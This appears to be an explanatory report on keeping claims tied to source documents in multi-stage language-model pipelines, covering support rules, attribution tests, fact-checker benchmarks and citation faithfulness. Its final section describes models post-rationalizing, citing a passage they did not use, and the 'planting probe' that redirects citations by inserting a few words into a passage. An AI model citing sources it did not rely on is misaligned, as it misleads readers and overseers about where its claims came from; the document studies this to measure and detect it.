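# Keeping claims tied to their sources in multi-stage AI pipelines

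## Pipelines of language models and the rule on unsupported claims

A pipeline of language models does a job in several steps, most of them calls to a language model, with each step working on text that earlier steps produced. In a pipeline that answers medical questions, for example, one call might search for studies, another summarise them, another compare the figures, and a last one write the answer. The person who asked usually sees only the answer, and any of these calls may have added something that none of the studies contains. The rule on unsupported claims is that a later step may assert only what the earlier steps, and in the end the source documents, support.

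### Models, agents, stages and handoffs

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or word fragment) is, given the text so far. It writes by picking one token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers train the model on a very large collection of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts tokens well. A call is one run of the model on one input, and the context window is the most text the model can take in during a call.

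Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes workflows from agents. In a workflow, program code fixes the order of the model calls, while in an agent, the model's output determines what happens next, such as which search to run, which file to open, or when to stop. The programmer Simon Willison praises a shorter definition from Anthropic, in which an agent is a model using tools in a loop.

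A stage is one step of a pipeline, usually one model call, that reads earlier texts and writes a new one. A handoff is the point where the output of one stage becomes the input of the next. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) uses a simple pipeline of five stages in a row, in which each call starts with no memory of the others. Only text passes between stages, so if an earlier stage writes down a rough estimate as a bare number, nothing in the next stage's input will show that it was an estimate. Handoffs work best when they are narrow. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently as long as they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must treat one another as long-lived peers.

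### Why designers split the work

The most obvious reason to use a pipeline is that the source material may be too long for a single model call. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) used a collection of 1,479 news articles totalling 1.19 million tokens. One of the models tested, with a context window of about a million tokens, could take in only about 80% of the collection at a time. A single call on this much material has to leave some of it out, and the omitted part may be important. A pipeline can split the material into chunks and process all of them. In hierarchical summarisation, for instance, a model summarises each chunk, then summarises groups of those summaries, and continues until one text remains.

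The other reason is specialisation. According to Anthropic's guide, models generally do better on a complex task when a separate call handles each consideration. The guide describes "prompt chaining", where each call processes the output of the previous one, as a way to make each call an easier task. Both reasons apply to research systems. In the Anthropic system that Willison discusses, a lead agent plans the work, and subagents, each with its own context window, search in parallel and condense what they find.

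These systems can get very large. Metropolitansky and Larson answered questions about the news collection using GraphRAG, in which a model extracts people, organisations and relationships from every chunk, writes reports on clusters of them, drafts partial answers from the reports and merges those answers into one. Each question involved about 114,000 texts, including the original chunks. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, working on a single mathematical proof.

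Splitting the work into stages adds opportunities for error, because each stage that writes new text can introduce a mistake, and later stages will build on it.

### Retrieval, hallucination and what a model already knows

Retrieval-augmented generation is the standard way of tying a model's output to documents. A search component finds passages relevant to the question, the system adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer. In Metropolitansky and Larson's terms, this process has a single generative step, because the search only copies passages and only the model can add or change anything. *REMORA* (2026), a paper on a voice assistant that helps people recall their own conversations, cites surveys that found retrieval reduces unsupported statements but does not eliminate them.

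Closed-domain hallucination is content that the source material does not support, produced by a model that was instructed to use only that material. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early definition and a simple example, a summary that includes information missing from the original article. OpenAI distinguished this from open-domain hallucination, where a model confidently gives false information about the world without reference to any particular input. The word "hallucination" on its own has since become ambiguous. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how its meaning spread from text not grounded in the input to factually wrong output in general, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines it as a plausible falsehood. That last definition excludes true statements, but a true statement that the source material does not support is still a closed-domain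 hallucination, which is the sense that matters for pipelines.

Some of the extra content comes from parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training and is hard to separate from what it takes from the prompt. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 Wikipedia excerpts on famous subjects and wrote twelve questions for each. They then replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, keeping the structure of the text and questions the same. A model relying only on the text should do equally well on both versions. All nine models did worse on the invented versions when a question required reasoning and its answer depended on the replaced details, with drops of up to 15.7%. Their wrong answers were seldom the real-world ones. Familiarity seems to help a model reason about a text less directly than by supplying remembered facts, which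 suggests that a filter for such facts would miss part of the influence of parametric knowledge.

To test whether a text supports a claim, researchers often use an entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model. It takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns the probabilities that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The order of the texts matters because "Ann bought a red car" implies "Ann bought a car", but not the reverse. Researchers must also choose how high the probability of implication has to be for a claim to count as supported. Cao and Dou set this threshold at 0.50 when counting unsupported details, while Metropolitansky and Larson tried values from 0.5 to 0.9 for the entailment models they tested.

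### The rule on a graph of texts

Stating the rule exactly requires knowing which texts were used to produce which others. Metropolitansky and Larson represent this with a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows that never lead back to where they started. Each point, or node, is a text. An arrow runs from text $u$ to text $v$ if $u$ was part of the input to the step that produced $v$. The roots, which have no incoming arrows, are the source documents or passages from them. The node with no outgoing arrow is the final output, $v^*$. All other nodes are intermediate texts. If a model summarises five chunks in one call, the graph has six nodes, five for the chunks and one for the summary.

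A pipeline may contain loops, such as one call writing drafts and another criticising them until one is good enough. The graph is still acyclic, because each new draft is a new text and therefore a new node. When an agent picks its own next step, nobody can draw the graph beforehand, but a log of the run is enough to draw it afterwards.

The sources of $v$, written $\mathrm{src}(v)$, are the texts with an arrow into $v$, and $C(v)$ is the set of claims in $v$. A claim is a self-contained statement that a reader can check against a text. A text supports a claim if a careful reader would infer the whole claim from it without outside knowledge. This definition of support has hard cases, which need a separate discussion. There are two rules.

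- The local rule: for every text $v$ that a stage writes, $\mathrm{src}(v)$ supports every claim in $C(v)$.
- The global rule: the source documents from which a path of arrows leads to $v^*$ support every claim in $C(v^*)$.

In both cases the texts count together, so they can jointly support a claim that none of them supports alone. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a claim that a company acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare. One text mentions one acquisition, another mentions the other, and a third describes the strategy.

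The arrows in the graph of a run record only what each stage had in its input. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of research on tracing evidence through agents, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that a search result can influence a decision without justifying it. An auditor can therefore use a complete graph to find where support for a claim might be, but still has to check whether the material there supports it.

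Obeying the local rule at every stage goes far toward satisfying the global rule but does not guarantee it. It would if "supports" meant strict logical implication, because the sources would imply everything in the first layer of texts, that layer would imply everything in the next, and so on to the end. Support in ordinary language is looser. Metropolitansky and Larson ask for strong implication, not certainty, and small gaps can add up. If each of five steps left a careful reader 95% sure, and the doubts were independent, the reader could be only about 77% sure that the whole chain holds. The local rule is still much easier to check, because a stage's inputs fitted into one call and will usually fit into a checker's call too, whereas the source documents may be far too long.

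### An invented example

The following trial and pipeline are invented. A source document reports the result of a drug trial, and three stages handle it in turn.

| Text | Wording | What the step does | Do its inputs support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source document | Of the 84 trial patients who took the drug, 51 reported less pain after four weeks. | (starting text) | (taken as given) |
| Extractor's output | Of the 84 trial patients who took the drug, 51 reported less pain after four weeks. | copies | yes |
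| Analyst's output | 61% of the trial patients who took the drug reported less pain after four weeks. | computes | yes, after a division |
| Writer's output | The drug relieves pain in most patients. | generalises | no |

The extractor adds nothing. The analyst's figure does not appear in the source, but it is supported because dividing 51 by 84 gives 0.607, which the analyst rounded. The writer's sentence sounds like a harmless paraphrase, but it breaks both rules because neither the analyst's text nor the source document supports it. "Most" is accurate for the trial, since 51 is more than half of 84. But "patients" now includes people who were never in the trial, the sentence leaves out the four weeks, and "relieves" makes the drug the cause. The source document contains nothing about patients who took no drug, and their pain may have faded just as often.

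Small changes to the example show how the local and global rules differ. Suppose the analyst mistakenly writes 71% and the writer repeats it. The writer has obeyed the local rule, but the analyst has broken it, and the final output breaks the global rule. Checking only the last stage against its own input would miss the error. Now suppose the writer instead turns the mistaken 71% into "more than half of the trial patients who took the drug reported less pain after four weeks". This final output obeys the global rule because the source document supports it, even though the analyst broke the local rule.

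### Support is not truth

Neither rule requires a claim to be true. Even if the drug in the example does relieve pain in most patients, the writer's sentence breaks the rule because nothing in the pipeline's documents shows it. If the trial's staff miscounted, "61%" is false but still consistent with the rule.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) uses two examples to distinguish whether an answer is true from whether the evidence supports it. In the first, a model correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital from its parametric knowledge, but the answer is unsupported because the evidence it was given does not contain that fact. In the second, a document wrongly states that water boils at 100°C at every altitude, and a model repeats this figure for the summit of Everest. The document supports the answer, but the answer is false because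 water boils near 70°C there. The paper also notes a practical advantage of checking support, which requires only the answer and the evidence, whereas checking truth requires access to the facts.

Measurements also show that an answer can be fully supported and still be wrong. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) scored several memory systems for agents on whether the stored conversations supported every checkable factual claim in an answer, and separately on whether the answer was correct. For one of them, SimpleMem, 82.3% of answers were fully supported but only 73.6% were both fully supported and correct, so 8.7% were fully supported but wrong. Conversely, as Wang and colleagues point out, a correct final answer does not reveal what evidence, if any, lay behind its claims.

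Obeying the rule protects readers from unsupported claims that the pipeline adds, but not from bad sources. It will also sometimes exclude a true and useful remark.

### Four ways to enforce the rule

The easiest way to enforce the rule is to write it into each stage's prompt, instructing the model to use only the text provided and add nothing. This works only if the model follows the instruction for every claim, even where its parametric knowledge offers a fuller answer, and models do not do so reliably. Metropolitansky and Larson start from the observation that models add unsupported content even under such instructions. Cao and Dou's experiment instructed each stage to write a "concise verified summary", but claims still drifted over the five stages.

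A designer can also check what the stages write. Anthropic's guide shows a programmatic check, labeled a "gate", between two calls. Such a gate can flag, correct or block a claim before the next stage reads it. Other checks run after the pipeline has finished, like the VeriTrail method, which traces a claim in the final output back through the intermediate texts. An ideal checker would catch every unsupported claim and let every supported one through, at a price the designer can afford. Such a checker exists for formal mathematics. The 1,000 agents that Martin describes wrote their proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step, so no agent could pass off an unproved statement as proved. Ordinary prose has no equivalent, and an entailment model gives only a probability that a source supports a claim, which is much weaker than a verified proof.

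Prevention by construction limits what a stage can output. If a stage may return only sentence numbers, and a program then looks those sentences up, the stage can choose a useless quotation but cannot invent one. VeriTrail collects its evidence this way. The method succeeds if no output the stage can produce breaks the rule, whatever the model inside it computes. A stage that can only copy is safe, but it cannot compute a figure such as the 61% in the pain trial.

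Finally, developers can train the model to keep to its input by default. Ideally, it would then obey the rule without a reminder, even on documents unlike any in its training data. Training can reduce the rate of unsupported claims. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4, after training aimed partly at this problem, scored 29 percentage points higher than the company's latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations on internal tests. However, a higher score doesn't show whether any particular claim is supported.

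## When a text supports a claim

The rule that a stage may assert only what its inputs support is no more exact than the test for support. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a standard test, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Roughly, a source supports a sentence if a reader would agree to the sentence with "according to this source" in front of it.

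### The "according to" test

Many sentences make no sense without the ones before them. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about George Harrison's first solo album, then asks how old he was when it came out, and the chatbot answers "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check that answer by itself. Rashkin and colleagues therefore test a paraphrase, which linguists call an explicature, that keeps the meaning but makes sense without the conversation. In this case it is "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A Wikipedia paragraph gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, so a reader who does the subtraction will agree that, according to the paragraph, he was 25.

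In the full definition, a sentence $s$, written in some context at time $t$, is attributable to a set of passages $P$ if four conditions hold:

- The system supplies $P$ along with $s$.
- A reader can tell what $s$ means in its context.
- The explicature of $s$ is a declarative sentence that can stand alone.
- A "generic hearer" would affirm, "with a chosen level of confidence", the statement "According to $P$, [the explicature of $s$]", read as of time $t$.

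The time matters for sentences like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which was false in 2010 and is true now. The definition doesn't cover questions or commands. A sentence with an unclear pronoun fails regardless of what the source contains. The human annotators in the study had to judge clarity before they saw the source, because otherwise they might have used it to interpret unclear sentences.

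The annotators judged whole outputs and failed any with even one unsupported detail. Judging sentence by sentence would have missed some errors, because two sentences can each be faithful to an article and still mislead together, for instance if they put events in the wrong order or if a pronoun now refers to someone else. Even a stage that only copies sentences can therefore introduce errors by how it arranges them.

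Metropolitansky and Larson use a similar standard for VeriTrail, with three verdicts. A claim is "Fully Supported" if the source strongly implies all of it. It is "Not Fully Supported" if the source contradicts, only weakly implies or omits some part of it. It is "Inconclusive" if the source is so ambiguous or conflicting that neither of the other verdicts is clearly better. A source can strongly imply a claim without stating it explicitly. If John never calls mentorship important but talks passionately about the mentorship programmes he tried to set up, the text strongly implies that he values them. If the text only describes his work on several team projects, it does not strongly imply that he thinks collaboration drives innovation.

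The two standards are close in practice, and the instructions for VeriTrail's annotators even suggest trying out the words "According to the news articles". They differ on how much confidence is required. AIS leaves that to the user, while "strongly implies" sets a level, though only in words. They also differ on conflicting sources. If one article says India is the most populous country and another says China is, a yes-or-no test has no good answer. VeriTrail's annotators could settle such a conflict by publication date, but not by deciding which article seemed more trustworthy. That restriction fits the rule on unsupported claims, which takes the source documents as given.

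### Splitting a text into claims

A paragraph can be partly supported, so most checkers split it into claims and judge each one. FActScore, an early example from Sewon Min and colleagues (2023), breaks a long answer into "atomic" facts and reports the share that a reference source supports.

It is hard to say when a fact is atomic. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. This splits into one claim per state, but the California claim could be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". They therefore drop atomicity as a goal and set three other requirements. The original text must entail each claim, the claims must cover everything checkable in the text, and each claim must keep the context it needs.

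Claimify uses a language model in three steps. It first removes whatever nobody could verify, such as the word "iconic" in a sentence about the American flag. It then looks for ambiguity. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the context doesn't settle which, Claimify sets the whole sentence aside. Otherwise it rewrites the sentence as standalone claims, with square brackets around anything it inferred from context. A gate built on Claimify would have to treat sentences that Claimify sets aside as failures, as AIS does, or vague sentences would pass because nobody could check them.

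Splitting a text into claims can introduce errors because a model generates the claims. On 396 chatbot answers, the original text entailed 99.0% of Claimify's claims, but only 89.1% of those from an older method called DnD. A method called VeriScore reached 99.2%, partly by being selective. Its claims covered 56.1% of the checkable details, compared with 87.6% for Claimify, and any details the splitter leaves out go unchecked.

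Lost context is harder to spot. Suppose a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles says that John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's views. A splitter might extract "John Smith supports government regulations". That looks complete, yet evidence that Smith opposes regulating AI would seem to refute it. Metropolitansky and Larson measured the problem by writing a version of each claim with as much context as possible, searching for evidence for both versions, and comparing the results. When they used Google Search, the missing context either changed the verdict or led to evidence that did not support the fuller claim in 19.4% of Claimify's cases. One of their examples is "Miller has been described as an architect", cut from a sentence calling him the architect of Trump's immigration policies. A search could confirm the short version with a page about a John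 Miller who designs buildings.

Researchers have not settled what a correct split is. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works relevant to formal methods for fact-checking and found none that formally specifies how to put a claim in checkable form. They point out that a checkable claim needs a definite quantity, period, population and measure, as well as resolved pronouns. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) offers a partial solution, which splits a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how to find evidence, but scores that evidence against the full claim.

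### Hard cases

Several texts may together support a claim, as in the example of the company that acquired two startups. The reader must still be sure that the reports describe different acquisitions, since two articles about one purchase would look much the same. Pooling texts is also risky when a claim names its source. *ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "According to the patient's chart, empagliflozin reduced a mortality endpoint". An abstract in the same pool may report the drug's effect, but the chart does not. The claim is unsupported because the attribution is part of it.

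Calculated figures are easier, because the definition of AIS allows arithmetic. The 61% in the pain trial passes for the same reason as Harrison's age. Hidden assumptions cause more trouble than the arithmetic. Rashkin and colleagues add the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, to get 558 minutes for the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical editions.

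A text that supports a claim about the members of a group may not support the same claim about the group. One claim in VeriTrail's tests was that NATO and its member states had supplied weapons to Ukraine. The evidence covered the United States and various EU countries. The model checking the claim wrote that the evidence did not mention NATO itself as a supplier, but still returned "Fully Supported". Metropolitansky and Larson count this as an error, which is correct under their standard because an alliance can decline to do what its members do separately. Totals are different, because a text that gives every member's spending does support a figure for their combined spending.

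Common knowledge is the hardest case to judge. Another claim was that NVIDIA collaborates with other tech giants. The evidence described work with Google's cloud business and with Oracle, and the checker accepted the claim because Oracle "is generally considered a tech giant". Nothing in the evidence said so, which makes this an error too. Banning all background knowledge would go too far, though, because nobody can read without any. Even in the Harrison example, the reader has to assume that "his album" is Harrison's. A workable rule is to allow knowledge of the language and of how people normally write, but not outside facts about the particular people and things in the claim. Human writers often rely on such facts. Only 54% of the clearly worded reference summaries that Rashkin and colleagues took from a news dataset were attributable to their articles. One summary placed the football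 club Blackpool at the bottom of its league. The article never mentioned this, perhaps because its author expected sports readers to know. A pipeline can easily avoid the NVIDIA error by naming the companies and leaving out "tech giants", or by retrieving a document that describes Oracle.

Dropping a qualifier can weaken a claim or strengthen it. "Ann bought a red car" supports "Ann bought a car", but "the drug reduced pain in mice" doesn't support "the drug reduced pain", because the shorter sentence seems to apply to people. Later sections report how often summaries overgeneralise in this way. Missing context can also make a supported claim look unsupported. In one VeriTrail test, the relevant line described "a region" where Nike's unit sales of clothing had fallen, and the heading "North America" was several lines above it. The checker selected the line without the heading, then rejected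 a correct claim about North America.

Finally, the evidence for a claim may be spread so thinly across a text that no single passage supports it. One summary of *Weyward*, a novel about three women, described their narratives as interconnected. VeriTrail's checker rejected the claim because the excerpts it had selected did not show strong links between the women. Someone who has read the whole book can infer the connection, so the book supports the claim even if no short selection from it does.

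### Whether support carries through a chain

Strict entailment is transitive, meaning that if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. If support were that strict, the local rule would guarantee the global rule.

The standards that people actually use are looser, as the words "with a chosen level of confidence" admit. A simple model is that A supports B if the probability of B given A, written $P(B \mid A)$, reaches some threshold $t$, such as 0.95. For a chain from A through B to C, probability theory gives

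$$P(C \mid A) \ge P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A, B).$$

Suppose B preserves everything in A that bears on C. Then a reader who has B learns nothing more about C by going back to A, so $P(C \mid A, B) = P(C \mid B)$, and the right-hand side is at least $t^2$. With a threshold of 0.95, this bound is about 0.90, already below the threshold. After $n$ such steps the guarantee shrinks to $t^n$, which is the slow loss in the earlier five-step example.

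If B leaves out something relevant, there is no useful guarantee. Suppose a source reads, "In March the board appointed Ann Lee chief executive, but she fell out with the chairman before her start date." A summariser writes, "In March the board appointed Ann Lee chief executive." A writer then adds, "Lee took over as chief executive." Suppose also that of 1,000 people appointed to such posts, 970 take office, and that 20 of the 1,000 fall out with the chairman before they start, of whom only 2 take office. The source strictly entails the summary, and the writer's claim is 97% likely given the summary alone, so both steps clear a threshold of 0.95. But the claim is only 10% likely given the source.

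Philosophers of science have studied the same problem. Rudolf Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) distinguishes evidence that makes a hypothesis highly probable from evidence that makes it more probable than before. Neither relation is transitive in general. High probability does carry over when the last step is an entailment, so if A makes B 95% likely and B entails C, then A makes C at least 95% likely. An increase in probability may not carry over even then. Learning that a card is black doubles the chance that it is the ace of spades, which entails that it is an ace, but the chance that it is an ace stays at one in thirteen. In 2003 Tomoji Shogenji proved that increases in probability do carry through a chain if the middle statement screens off the first from the last, meaning that once we know whether the middle statement is true, learning the first doesn't change the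 probability of the last.

The order of the steps therefore matters. Strict condensing followed by loose inference can fail completely, as it did with Ann Lee, but strictly restating a loose inference does no further harm. Many pipelines use the risky order, shortening text in early stages and interpreting it in late ones. Metropolitansky and Larson used the safer order to label claims from book summaries. People who had read the books had already judged older claims faithful. When a model found that one of these claims made a new claim necessarily true, the new claim took the older one's label, and a person reviewed every match. This settled 48% of the 734 claims.

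A pipeline that follows the local rule at every handoff satisfies the global rule only if the steps are strict, or else few and strong, and the intermediate texts keep whatever would count against a later claim. Checking the writer against its own input cannot reveal Lee's quarrel with the chairman, because that input no longer contains it. *The Warrant Gap* uses the label "undercutter" for evidence that seems to support a claim locally but is defeated by missing context or conditions. To catch such cases, a designer has to compare the final claim with the source documents, or test each intermediate text for omissions as well as additions.

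### How far people agree

Any score for an automatic checker depends on human labels, and people disagree about support. Rashkin and colleagues trained nine full-time annotators and had five of them judge each output. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether the source supported the output 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the task. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), ranged from 0.69 to 0.79. Two of the paper's authors also judged a small sample as experts. Alpha between them and the annotators was lower, at 0.61 for summaries and 0.54 for answers to questions. The experts were stricter. For example, the annotators accepted a document that gave only the surname "Mayer" as evidence about John Mayer, but the experts did not.

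Longer sources make the judgement harder. VeriTrail's five annotators checked claims about the news against nine or ten articles at a time, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.49. It was 0.68 for the 56% of claims where no annotator reported uncertainty, and 0.38 for the rest. Metropolitansky and Larson found that some disagreements were slips, but others came from reasonable differences in reading the claim or the evidence. When readings reasonably differ, no checker can give a verdict that everyone accepts. The annotators reported uncertainty about many of these claims, which suggests that a gate should have an "uncertain" output that sends a claim to a person.

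### How well automatic checkers judge a single step

The main public test is LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven datasets of documents and claims with human labels. Its test set has 29,320 claims. Scores are in balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. The benchmark comes from the researchers who built MiniCheck, a small model that was trained on synthetic examples and matched GPT-4 at this task in 2024. The table combines results from *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) and *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026).

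| Checker | Size | Balanced accuracy (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | undisclosed | 75.9 | Rao and colleagues |
| MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion parameters | 77.4 | Rao and colleagues |
| ThinknCheck | 1 billion parameters | 78.1 | Rao and colleagues |
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion parameters | 79.5 | Hobbs and Hinson |
| GauntletScore | three models combined | 79.5 | Hobbs and Hinson |

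ThinknCheck writes a short rationale before its verdict. When trained to give only the verdict, the same small model scored 57.5%. GauntletScore breaks each claim into parts, asks models from different companies about them, and counts evidence against a claim only if two models agree. This helps most when the claim is a summary several sentences long and the source is a full news article. On those summaries, GauntletScore reached 76.5%, while the six single models with the best averages scored between 64% and 68%. On claims from Wikipedia, it did worse than one of its own component models.

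A checker with average accuracy near 80% can still miss many unsupported claims. Two of the models inside GauntletScore, used alone, each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If a pipeline wrote 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported, a checker with those rates would catch 67 and miss 33. It would also flag 99 of the 900 supported claims, so most of its alarms would be false. Checking is more accurate when the checker may abstain. When both models were highly confident that the document supported a claim, which happened for a fifth of the test set, they were right 98.7% of the time.

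Small checkers still struggle with claims that depend on a calculation. Rao and colleagues turned school arithmetic problems into 2,634 pairs of documents and claims, half of them with a wrong result. ThinknCheck got 52.2% right and MiniCheck-7B 51.3%, barely better than chance. Extra training on science and arithmetic raised ThinknCheck to 61.0%, but a designer would do better to have ordinary code recompute the figure. Small checkers also struggle with unfamiliar subjects. On a set of scientific claims, MiniCheck-7B scored 50.0% and ThinknCheck 64.7%.

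Top scores have barely moved, although language models improved enormously between 2024 and late 2026. On a sample of about 3,000 claims, a general frontier model scored 79.6% alone and GauntletScore 80.0%, a difference too small to be meaningful. Faulty labels may explain why such different systems score so similarly. GPT-4o-mini disagreed with about 21% of the labels in the benchmark's development set, but Rao and colleagues did not examine which were right. On ExpertQA, one of the eleven datasets, GauntletScore and the six leading single models all score between 59% and 61%, which could reflect faulty labels or a hard task. The choice of metric also matters, since *InFi-Check* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 72.9% for MiniCheck on a test with the same name as the benchmark. Human disagreement surely keeps the highest achievable score below 100%, but nobody has shown that the limit is 80%.

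In all these tests, the checker can read the document in one go or in a few pieces. Metropolitansky and Larson also ran a version of MiniCheck on whole books and on their news collection. Its balanced accuracy was about 69% on both, and it caught only 60% of the unsupported claims about the books and 43% of those about the news. A designer who compares final claims directly with the source documents to catch omissions will therefore be using such a checker on the kind of input where it performs worst.

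## Whether the cited source is the one the model used

A passage can support a claim even if the model did not use it to produce the claim. For example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany may write this from memory and then cite a retrieved passage that supports it. A support checker will accept the citation, even though it misrepresents where the claim came from.

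### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the claim. They call it faithful if three conditions hold:

- The document is one of those that the system retrieved for the model.
- The document supports the claim.
- The document had a causal effect on the claim.

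They introduced the term post-rationalization for one way of failing the last condition, in which the model answers from parametric knowledge and then cites a passage that seems to fit. Suppose one retrieved document gives Berlin as the capital and another is about Berlin's nightlife. If the model answers from memory and cites the first document, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and the output looks exactly like that of a model that had used the document. If it cites the second because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is also incorrect, which a support checker can catch.

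Some systems post-rationalize by design, writing the answer first and then searching for documents to support it in a separate step. A pipeline whose last stage adds references to a finished report works this way. Its citations may all be correct, but they don't show what the writing stage relied on. Asking the model to cite as it writes makes faithful citations possible but does not guarantee them.

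### The planting probe

If a model cites what it used, then adding irrelevant text to the context should not change its citations as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues turned this idea into an experiment, which later work calls the planting probe:

1. The model answers a question from retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The experimenter copies a few words of the answer into a passage that the model did not cite for that statement.
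3. The model answers again, and the experimenter checks whether it now cites the altered passage for the same statement.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave five passages to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and asked who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him. Passage 4, part of the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4 and ran the prompt again. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4 instead, although passage 1 was still in the prompt and supported the claim.

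Wallat and colleagues had run the original probe on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to ground its answers in documents. In one case, they added the name "Carl Weathers" to Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited the speech as a source for who played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films. Overall, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random, 57% when the model had identified it as relevant but had not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

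The 57% figure covers only the 476 runs in which the original words reappeared in the new answer. As a share of all 702 attempts, it would be 39%. Command R+ also cited about three documents per statement on average, so it could add the altered passage to its citations without dropping any of the others.

### A control, and three trained agents

Khan and Bhuyan made the probe stricter by requiring exactly one citation per sentence, so that the altered passage had to replace the original source. They also added a control. A model might cite the altered passage even if nobody had planted any words in it, so they subtracted that rate:

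$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{not planted}).$$

Their main measure plants the words in a passage that was retrieved but not cited. The control rate for this measure must be zero, because the input without the planted words is identical to the original. The model always picked the most probable next token, so it would give the same answer, again without citing the passage. When they instead used a passage from an unrelated question, they had to measure the control rate, and found 17 citations in 7,625 cases.

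The control made a large difference when the altered passage was one that the answer already cited for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan deliberately chose such passages, so if any citation of the passage counted, the rate was 100% even without planting. The base model's rates of 79% to 90% after planting therefore don't show that post-rationalization was widespread. When only citations attached to the matching sentence counted, the attributable rates were between 11% and 20%.

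They also tested three search agents that other groups had built from the same base model using reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer, and whatever led to correct answers becomes more likely. None of the rewards depended on whether the citations were right. (The section on training covers rewards for citing.) The table gives the attributable rates on the main measure, in percent.

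| Questions from | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

On two of the Wikipedia datasets, about one citation in seven followed the planted words. The rate on web text was much lower for every model, and Khan and Bhuyan could not tell whether the passages or the longer answers caused this. Training on correct answers did not help. Only one of the twelve comparisons between an agent and the base model was statistically significant, and in that one R-Search did worse than the base model on RAGTruth by 3.0 percentage points.

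The training may still have had an effect. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 7 points, which is half the base model's rate on NQ, so it could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter in that rate. For Search-R1 on NQ, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.9 points better than the base model to 4.2 points worse.

The design also limits how far the result applies to agents in use. Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages so that differences in searching would not affect the comparison. But these agents learned to search repeatedly and choose their own evidence, and they might cite differently when they do. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of the NQ questions, against 30% for the base model, so the two rates cover somewhat different questions. The study also had no model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it could not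 separate the effect of the reward from that of the extra training. A model with 7 billion parameters is also tiny by the standards of late 2026, so the study cannot show whether the strongest current models follow planted words more often or less.

### What a moved citation proves

Khan and Bhuyan argue that if a citation moves to the planted words, it was never evidence of where the answer came from. They are partly right, because a citation that four planted words can redirect is a poor guide to the model's sources. But the original citation could still have been faithful. The model may have taken Ledger's name from passage 1 in both runs and chosen the citation separately, by looking for matching words. In that case the first citation meets all three of Wallat and colleagues' conditions, though only by luck.

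Evidence from inside a model makes it plausible that a model may cite a source other than the one it used. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find which components change the output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the components behind citations relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the passage and the answer mentioned the same person or thing.

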